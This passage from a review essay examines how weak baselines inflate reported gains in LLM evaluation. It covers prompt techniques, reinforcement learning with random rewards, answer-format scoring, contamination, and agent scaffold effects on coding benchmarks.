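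|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.8 | 47.3 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 40.0 | 44.4 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 20.5 | 22.2 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| OpenBookQA (science, multiple choice) | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 57.7 | 57.9 | 68.8 | 69.1 |

Repetition helps most on mathematics when the model must answer without showing its working, which is a very poor baseline. On GSM8K, scores fall by 55.8 points when working is forbidden, and repetition recovers 7.5 of them. If the model can show its working, repetition adds 0.1 points. On MMLU-Pro, which ReasonLab also used, repetition adds only 0.2 points to direct answers, so a null result on multiple-choice questions is not surprising.

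Leviathan and colleagues found much the same when they asked for step-by-step answers, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties, and they never claimed a large gain in that setting. Repeating the prompt is still a reasonable choice when an answer has to be short and fast, because it doesn't lengthen the output.

The effect also depends on the model. Vaugrante and colleagues found a significant gain from a similar technique only for the two Llama 3 models, and *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, not the passage that came with it, and found no effect.

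Images are an exception, because repetition still helps when the model reasons in writing. Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question, so the model processed the image again after reading the question. All 12 models they tested improved on average, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained about as much when it answered directly (1.3 points) as when it could write out its reasoning (1.4).

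### How techniques age

A technique that helped an older model may do nothing for its successor. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested four techniques on three pairs of older and newer models writing Python functions: solved examples, a step-by-step request, a request to express the steps as code, and examples with both correct and deliberately wrong explanations. Each model attempted 195 functions three times with each prompt. They report relative changes, but the table gives percentage points calculated from their counts and averaged over the three runs.

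| Model | Score without technique | Solved examples | Step by step | Steps as code | Right and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | +4.3 | −0.5 | −3.1 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 36.9 | −2.1 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7 | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 | −1.7 | +5.0 |

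The step-by-step request for Mistral is the clearest case of a technique losing its benefit, going from a gain of 3.4 points to a loss of 1.5. The gain from solved examples shrank for GPT but grew for Mistral, and examples with right and wrong explanations helped all three newer models. The pattern fits ReasonLab's results, in which a bare request to reason stopped helping once the model already reasoned.

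These differences are small for a sample of 195 functions, where a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Rudyk and colleagues did not test them for significance. Their GPT-4o scores also averaged 6.5 points lower than those in the study they partly replicated, which used the same functions and the same three kinds of prompt. That unexplained gap is larger than any effect in the table. The two Mistral models also differ in size, with 7 billion and 123 billion parameters, so the changes between them may have more to do with scale than with age.

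### The case for the techniques

Preet and colleagues did not tune their prompts for each model, so they call their results lower bounds on what a tuned version could achieve. Their prompt for self-generated examples kept wording about "failure modes" and sensors even when the questions were about medicine and mathematics.

Tuning could matter a lot, because the same prompt can have opposite effects on two models. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, replaced ordinary step-by-step prompts with a request for very short notes on 120 mathematics problems. Phi-4 Mini Reasoning rose from 83 correct answers to 98, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88 to 56.

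Some of Phi's gain came from a limit on output length. On 60 new problems, Zhang and Zhang found that asking for concise reasoning raised Phi's score by an average of 18.3 points with a limit of 2,048 tokens, but by 6.7 points with a limit of 4,096. Longer answers had often hit the limit before reaching a result, so raising it would have produced much of the gain without a new prompt.

Tuning can also raise the baseline. Preet and colleagues did not tune the direct prompt for each model either, so it is unclear whether tuning both the techniques and the direct prompt would widen or close the gap between them.

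ReasonLab's multiple-choice format is a better objection to its findings. Its null results for reasoning models may not extend to long written answers or to work with tools. Self-generated examples were originally developed for mathematical reasoning, and the study's only dedicated mathematics set had 30 questions. The study also took one answer per question, so it left out techniques that need several samples, such as voting.

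Techniques that add information to the prompt are the best supported. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, tested more than a thousand prompts for detecting psychological concepts in people's writing, such as negative beliefs about oneself. They wrote several versions of the definition, the task and the coding rules, combined them at random, and kept the combination that agreed best with human coders on a training set. This procedure helped most, followed by choosing solved examples in the same way. Expert roles, step-by-step requests and explanations attached to the examples brought smaller, less consistent gains.

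The best prompt improved agreement with human coders by up to 65% over an ineffective one. That figure overstates the gain over an ordinary prompt. But a definition can tell the model how these particular researchers use a term, which it cannot work out alone.

A background document helps for the same reason only if it contains something the model does not already know. In ReasonLab, the models wrote the documents themselves, so the documents added no outside facts and could introduce errors. Preet and colleagues did not test documents from other sources.

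## Were some gains from reinforcement learning only repairs of the baseline?

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, but researchers usually measure its benefit in the same way, by subtracting the score before training from the score after it. A poor baseline can therefore inflate the measured gain here too.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, for example 16. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the tokens in the better solutions more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, sets the strength of the push for solution i as

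Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then gets a normalized reward of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correctness check with rules that carry little or no information about correctness. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

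| A solution earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

An earlier version of the abstract reported gains of 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers and 16.4 points from rewarding boxed answers. The gain from random rewards was 21.4 points in both versions.

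Random rewards gave little or no gain, and sometimes a loss, on Llama models and on OLMo, a family of models with open training data. The gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the test. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, random rewards added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

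### The starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu critiqued seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in 2025, including "Spurious Rewards". They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developers' official figure or with a standardized evaluation. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in the standardized evaluation, and 63.6% and 64.8% in two other reinforcement learning papers. In quite a few cases, a paper's trained model scored lower than the untrained model did elsewhere. They suggest that better prompts, answer parsing, sampling settings and output limits could have produced much of the gain without training.

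With 49.4% as the baseline B and 64.3% as the ordinary score O, the usual split of a gain gives these figures for the published results:

| Reward | Score after training (T) | Reported gain (T − B) | Repair (O − B) | New gain (T − O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Box only | 63.2 | 13.8 | 14.9 | −1.1 |

By this estimate, repairing the baseline accounts for about 70% of the gain from random rewards, half of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and all of the gain from rewarding the use of a box.

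The subtraction mixes two evaluation set-ups, however. The scores after training come from Shao and colleagues' prompt and software, and the 64.3% comes from someone else's. Some of the official scores that the critics used also came from prompts with solved examples, while the reinforcement learning papers often used none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not fully fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few solved examples to the prompt.

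A commenter who checked the critique's figures raised the more serious objection that a better set-up might add about 15 points to every model, including the trained one. The model trained on random rewards would then score about 86% and keep its full 21.4-point gain. A fair comparison needs four scores, and the critics lacked the trained model's score in the better set-up. They replied that they could not measure it because, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They accepted the commenter's narrower conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for anyone to be confident in their claims.

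### The trained model with a better prompt

Shao and colleagues had meanwhile run their own prompt comparison, which they put in an appendix. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts and recorded how many of its answers the scorer could parse.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default (reason step by step, box the answer) | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
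| Detailed instructions from the standardized evaluation | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Latin placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum…") | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The placeholder text, which typesetters use to fill empty pages, has nothing to do with mathematics. It raised the score by 19.4 points with no training, 2 points less than the gain from training on random rewards. Shao and colleagues note that other meaningless texts do not always help, so finding this one was partly luck.

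The Spurious Rewards team then repeated the training with each prompt. Three of the prompts (Qwen's default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo's) led to similar scores after training, although their starting scores differed by up to 13.8 points. This goes against the commenter's scenario, since a better prompt raised the untrained model's score much more than the trained model's. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team's follow-up post, describes the results as robust across prompts. That is fair for the final scores, but the gain depended heavily on the starting prompt. If random-reward training ends near 70.8% with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt too, it gains about 8 points there instead of 21. The post links to code, models and training logs, which should help outsiders check the results.

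Another of the seven papers allows a cleaner comparison because all its scores come from one study. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 79.2% on MATH-500. Putting the same example in the untrained model's prompt raised the score to 75.4%, so 24.4 of the 28.2 points needed no training. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the untrained model scored 22.4% without the example and 37.4% with it, while the trained model scored 40.2%. Training therefore gained about 18 points over the untrained model without the example, but only about 3 over the same model with it.

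Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found one reason for the low starting score. Qwen's default prompt wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, but base models have not been trained on conversations in that form. Removing the template substantially raised the Qwen base models' scores on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was adaptation to the template.

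### Small tests and lucky runs

A gain can also be too large because the score after training is too high. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the 64.3% figure, measured how much mathematics scores vary when the model stays the same. Across 20 runs of each of nine models, with only the random seed for sampling changed, accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points. It varied most on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40, so a single question is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the share of unlikely tokens excluded from sampling moved them by up to 8.

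They then retested four models on AIME 2024 with one standard setup. All four came from further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which already reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| II-1.5B | 34.2 | 32.0 |

The improvements claimed for these methods were within the range of variation in the starting model's own scores when the seed and sampling settings changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 30 runs on such small tests. This averages out the randomness from sampling, but at 40% accuracy, the choice of 30 questions still gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

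They found larger gains from reinforcement learning on base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, although the trained models often still scored below the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

### Format repair

One possible reason random rewards raise a score is that training makes answers easier for the scorer to read. Before training, the scorer could not read about a fifth of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with the default prompt. In the one-example study, about 20% of the model's MATH-500 responses ended by repeating themselves, which can keep a response from reaching a final answer, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. When Shao and colleagues rewarded models only for avoiding obvious repetition, the Qwen2.5-Math models improved and most of the others did not.

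Readability cannot explain all of the accuracy gain. The placeholder text raised the share of readable answers by 5.2 percentage points but raised accuracy by 19.4. Readable but wrong answers fell from 29.5% to 15.3% of the total, so the model was solving more problems, not just giving more answers that the scorer could read.

Format repair is a much better explanation for gains outside mathematics. Developers often test a model trained on mathematics on general multiple-choice questions and treat a higher score as a sign that its new skills transfer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated answers from released models, before and after training, and scored each answer twice. The first scoring used extractors copied from public code, several of which look first or only for a boxed answer. The second used a single extractor that accepts boxed or plain-text answers. On 500 ARC-Challenge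 questions, one model gained 30.6 points with a box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the more flexible extractor on the same outputs.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points with the flexible extractor, and Lyu attributes 82% of the gain to format. The estimate was 77% when language models read the answers instead, so it does not depend much on Lyu's extractor. The untrained models had often written "The correct answer is B", and training led them to put the B in a box. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training method, almost none of the gain came from format, so the 82% may not apply to larger models.

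Lyu found almost no format gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K with extractors that read the boxed answer. Both the untrained and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the flexible extractor could find. These percentages exclude responses in which it found no answer, such as those lost to repetition, but they suggest that misplaced answers were not the main reason for the untrained model's low score on MATH-500.

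### Strategies the model already had

Shao and colleagues instead favor the explanation that training makes the model use a good strategy more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on random rewards, the share with code rose above 90%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

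The same change is possible without training. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model is worse at mathematics when it writes code. Qwen2.5-7B's gains from training came almost entirely from problems where it stopped using code. Training therefore increased each model's use of a strategy it already had, although the two strategies differed.

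Code explains only part of these gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its accuracy on MATH-500.

#### How a coin toss can favour one strategy

Coin-toss rewards should push each strategy up as often as down, so on average the model should stay the same. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference from this expectation to clipping, which limits updates in GRPO. The algorithm updates the model several times on the same batch of solutions. Clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability further up once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, or further down once it falls below 0.8 times.

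For a token with a probability of 0.85, clipping sets an upper limit of 1.02 and a lower limit of 0.68. Since no probability can exceed 1, only downward pushes are ever stopped. A token with a probability of 0.02 soon reaches either of its limits, 0.024 or 0.016. The remaining pushes therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely. If a model's usual approach is good, its score rises; otherwise it stays flat or falls. Without clipping, random rewards brought no improvement on average, but results varied widely between runs and some still improved a lot.

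Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the role of the algorithm more directly in a 2025 note. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two algorithms that give an unbiased estimate of the right direction for each update. Correct rewards raised the model's score, but random rewards left it flat. With GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping, random rewards could change the score considerably. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two options with equal average rewards. It drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, unlike a standard unbiased method.

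Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, explain the gains differently. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it writes fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded. Both explanations depend on something the model could already do.

### Test questions in the training data

A model might also have been trained on the test questions. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it wrote out the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and correctly answered 2.0%. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data.

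If random rewards mainly helped the model recall memorized answers, the gains should disappear on new problems. Wu and colleagues tested this with long, generated arithmetic expressions that could not have appeared in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only after training. On tests that the model had probably seen, training on incorrect rewards made it much better at completing the wording of those problems. The small gains on AIME 2025 are also consistent with memorization, although harder and less familiar questions would also explain them.

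But memorization does not explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo models. In one experiment, they trained two saved versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored solutions with the same coin-toss rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training and the other from the start of a later, more task-focused stage. With solutions written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Because both versions trained on the same solutions, solution quality cannot explain why one learned more, which is a problem for the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.

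Mao and colleagues also trained a model on prompts that paired a normal instruction for solving mathematics problems with a question made of random tokens. Its score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, though many runs gained much less. When they removed the instruction as well, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no mathematics problems and no information about correct answers, so it is hard to see how it could have taught the model mathematics.

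This variation between runs may explain some of the disagreement. The later version of OLMo-2 gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs with solutions written by the earlier version, but its best run reached 80.0%. A study that trains a model once or twice on random rewards could easily find a large gain or none. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. It calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

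### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, asked when the surprising results hold. They propose that random rewards help only if the model can already do the task some of the time. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model writes n solutions to a problem and c of them are correct, then

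pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct solutions out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or 73%. A model that rarely gets an answer right in one attempt can therefore have a high pass@k, which suggests that the ability is there but unreliable.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Operation is a section of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and SynLogic is a set of generated logic puzzles.

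| Test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Box only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 44.4 |

Random rewards added 26.4 points on Operation. The model could not complete a single truncated Operation question word for word, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.7 points on MATH-500 with random rewards but gained 8.8 on Operation, from a baseline of 60.4%. Its results weaken the idea that Qwen models are special.

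On SynLogic, the untrained model almost always failed. Rewarding it for boxing its answer made no difference, so unreadable answers were probably not lowering the score. Random rewards added 8.7 points and correct rewards added 41.1, the best evidence in these studies that reinforcement learning can do more than repair a baseline. On BBH, random rewards lowered the score by 12.5 points.

A random-reward run can serve as a control because any gain it produces did not need information about which answers were correct. This control reproduces 55% of the correct-reward gain on MATH-500 and 21% on SynLogic. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both such controls and tests on several model families. Its revised abstract states that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models ["do not reflect genuine capability improvements"].

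These experiments used small open models and little computing power compared with the leading companies. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of "Spurious Rewards", writes that much small-scale open work of this kind is "to some extent about formatting". Lambert expects larger-scale training to teach models new behaviours, and guesses that post-training used 1% to 3% of the total computation for OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and 10% to 30% for its successor, o3.

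## Are the newest models and agents still sensitive?

On short questions with fixed answers, the prompt has little effect on recent reasoning models' scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared four public programs for running the science test GPQA Diamond, each with a different prompt. The LM Evaluation Harness prompts the model to think step by step and sets the temperature to 0. OpenAI's program for its open gpt-oss models requests only the letter of the chosen option and sets the temperature to 1. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at its high reasoning setting with different prompts and temperatures, and the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much between runs with identical settings.

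The standard error on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is 3 points at 77% accuracy, so the test would have detected a 20-point swing but could easily miss a prompt effect of 2 or 3 points. Preet and colleagues also found that no prompting technique measurably helped reasoning models on multiple-choice questions.

### Tests that still show large effects

A leading company's 2026 model can still score 39 percentage points lower with an unsuitable prompt. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two Claude models on nine tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal questions. They used LegalBench's own prompts, which contain five or six solved examples. In one task, the model decides whether a contract clause includes a promise not to sue. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses, although about half of them contain no such promise. On the 154 clauses kept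 for the final comparison, it scored 53.9%, compared with 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 96.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the same prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the rule, the clause and a request for a yes or no, it scored 92.9%.

Simpson and colleagues are affiliated with Aethis, a company whose own system scored 97.4% on this task. The system leads GPT-5.4 by 43.5 points with the original prompt and by 4.5 with the simpler one, so 39.0 points of the original lead come from a poor baseline. Simpson and colleagues warn readers about this, but they retested only one of the five tasks on which GPT-5.4 had done badly, and their combined comparison still includes the low scores.

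Layout also matters in very long prompts. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. A program wrote out the same facts as plain text, prose, tables and Markdown, a notation for headings and lists. Five models then answered questions about single facts. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model was nearly perfect in every format. Differences appeared in longer prompts, as these accuracy scores show:

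| Model and nominal prompt length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 |

No format is best throughout. Plain text takes the fewest tokens (about 374,000 at the longest setting, against 512,000 for tables), which might explain why Sonnet 5 did best with it there. But Haiku did far worse with plain text than with the longer formats. Each score comes from 20 questions asked three times, so Sonnet 5's 20-point spread amounts to four questions. In three quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown at the longest setting, Sonnet 5 said it had too little information, so the layout partly changed how often it declined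 to answer.

Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so researchers can only check whether a model repeats its choice. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three factual tests and three surveys of political and social values. It defined consistency as the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. Consistency was 0.873 on the factual tests and 0.743 on the surveys when only the layout changed, and 0.485 and 0.328 when the order of the options changed.

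The 0.485 figure is probably too low. Across the variants of a question, a model's most common answer appears at least as often as the correct one, so average consistency cannot be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right, yet mid-sized models from these families score above 80% on ARC-Challenge, one of the three tests. Kamal and colleagues name only the families, so they may have used very small models. Their program may also have counted the same answer as different when reordering the options changed its letter.

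Evidence on medical questions mostly concerns older models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) studied GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several specialised medical models. In one example, a model kept the correct diagnosis after a change of vocabulary but named the JSON field "My answer is" instead of "answer", so a strict scoring program would have missed the diagnosis. The diagnosis itself was wrong after a change of sentence structure.

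### Why the results differ

Solved examples explain part of the disagreement. The prompts that Epoch AI compared contained none, so gpt-oss had no pattern of answers to copy. GPT-5.4's bias towards "yes" disappeared with a simpler prompt that removed the examples, but that prompt also changed the instructions. GPT-4o's large spread across separators also arose in prompts with solved examples.

Written reasoning reduces the effect of layout, as the experiments on option order and prompting techniques showed. It helps less when the question contains errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop of any leading model in the test. Unlike layout changes, typing errors can destroy information, such as a name or a number.

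The scoring method also makes a large difference. Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 12 prompt templates. When the program ranked the answer options by probability, Gemma-2-9B's scores on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and a second model marked it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. This change in scoring also raised the correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

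This comparison changes both how the model answers and how the program marks the answers, so the result can't be attributed to tolerant marking alone. On MATH, where the ordinary program already checked whether two expressions were mathematically equal, both methods gave stable scores. The large differences between models in the Format Sensitivity Index study likewise came mostly from answers that the marking program could not read.

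A model's average score can stay stable across prompt templates while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark a model's answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% in GPQA Diamond. Random sampling did not cause the changes, because the model always chose the most probable token. People comparing average scores can often ignore these changes, unless they also need the answer to a particular question.

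Epoch AI, Eliav, and Simpson and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is still unclear how much layout affects those models on long prompts or prompts with examples.

### Agents and their scaffolds

Developers increasingly test models as agents that work on a task in many steps. An agent's scaffold sets its instructions and tools, so it controls much more than the layout of a question. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

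The public leaderboard suggests an even larger effect, though different teams built its entries at different times. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a single model's scores with different scaffolds span a median of 15.6 points, but even repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold differ by a median of 5.4 points. Three such submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems, so the scaffold probably changed between them.

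The gap between scaffolds seems to shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the narrower range combines two models and covers fewer scaffolds.

A controlled experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. It tested three open models on the same 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. The mini-swe-agent scaffold offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

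| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the choice of task 32%. Token use varied more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. The high scores limit what the study can show, because a model that solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 points from a better scaffold. Inkling, the weakest model, had the most room to improve and the largest spread across scaffolds. Dan and colleagues report final scores for the strongest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with only one scaffold each.

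Adding tasks to a benchmark does not solve the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and calculated how reliably each one ranks models. With V for variance, their formula is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

where t is the number of tasks, s is the number of scaffolds, and V(model × scaffold) measures how much better some models work with particular scaffolds. Suppose that V(model) and V(model × scaffold) are equal. With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark has. With four scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

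On the real benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Many of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are uncertain.

Agent benchmarks also have a version of the answer-extraction problem. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the earlier SWE-Bench Pro. In one task, the hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". In 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the grading program failed because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. A new scaffold that happened to keep agents from editing such files would have scored higher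 even if their code were no better.

### A weak default scaffold as the baseline

Benchmark developers often supply a simple scaffold, such as Terminal-Bench's Terminus 2, so that every model runs under the same conditions. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 4.6 using Terminus 2 at 28th on the leaderboard, with a score of 62.9%. Anyone who announces a new scaffold can compare it with the default and report the difference as a gain.

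The default scaffold can be a very poor baseline. *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests whether agents can find software vulnerabilities, compared Terminus 2 with two model developers' own scaffolds. Kimi-K2.6 solved 3.7% of the tasks with Terminus 2 and 16.7% with its developer's Kimi Code. Qwen3.7-Max solved none with Terminus 2 and 13.3% with Qwen Coder. Kimi-K2.6 made more tool calls with Terminus 2 than with Kimi Code, so its lower score was not simply a result of stopping early.

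Suppose a third scaffold brings Kimi-K2.6 to 18%. The scaffold's developers could report a gain of 14.3 points over Terminus 2, but Kimi Code already recovers 13.0 of those points, so only 1.3 are new. Extra attempts can inflate the gain further, as in the scaffold searches that Wang and colleagues repeated with equal computation, and leaked test material can too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites evidence that an official scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service test, loads example data that overlap with the test tasks.

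As with prompts, the right baseline depends on the purpose. A customer choosing between complete products can count all 14.3 points, because the scaffold is part of the product. Someone judging the new scaffold's design can count only 1.3 points. Hardy and colleagues similarly treat a good match between model and scaffold as useful information when ranking products and as error when ranking models.

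Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to measure the best available performance. It warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test.

### Interfaces and hosting providers

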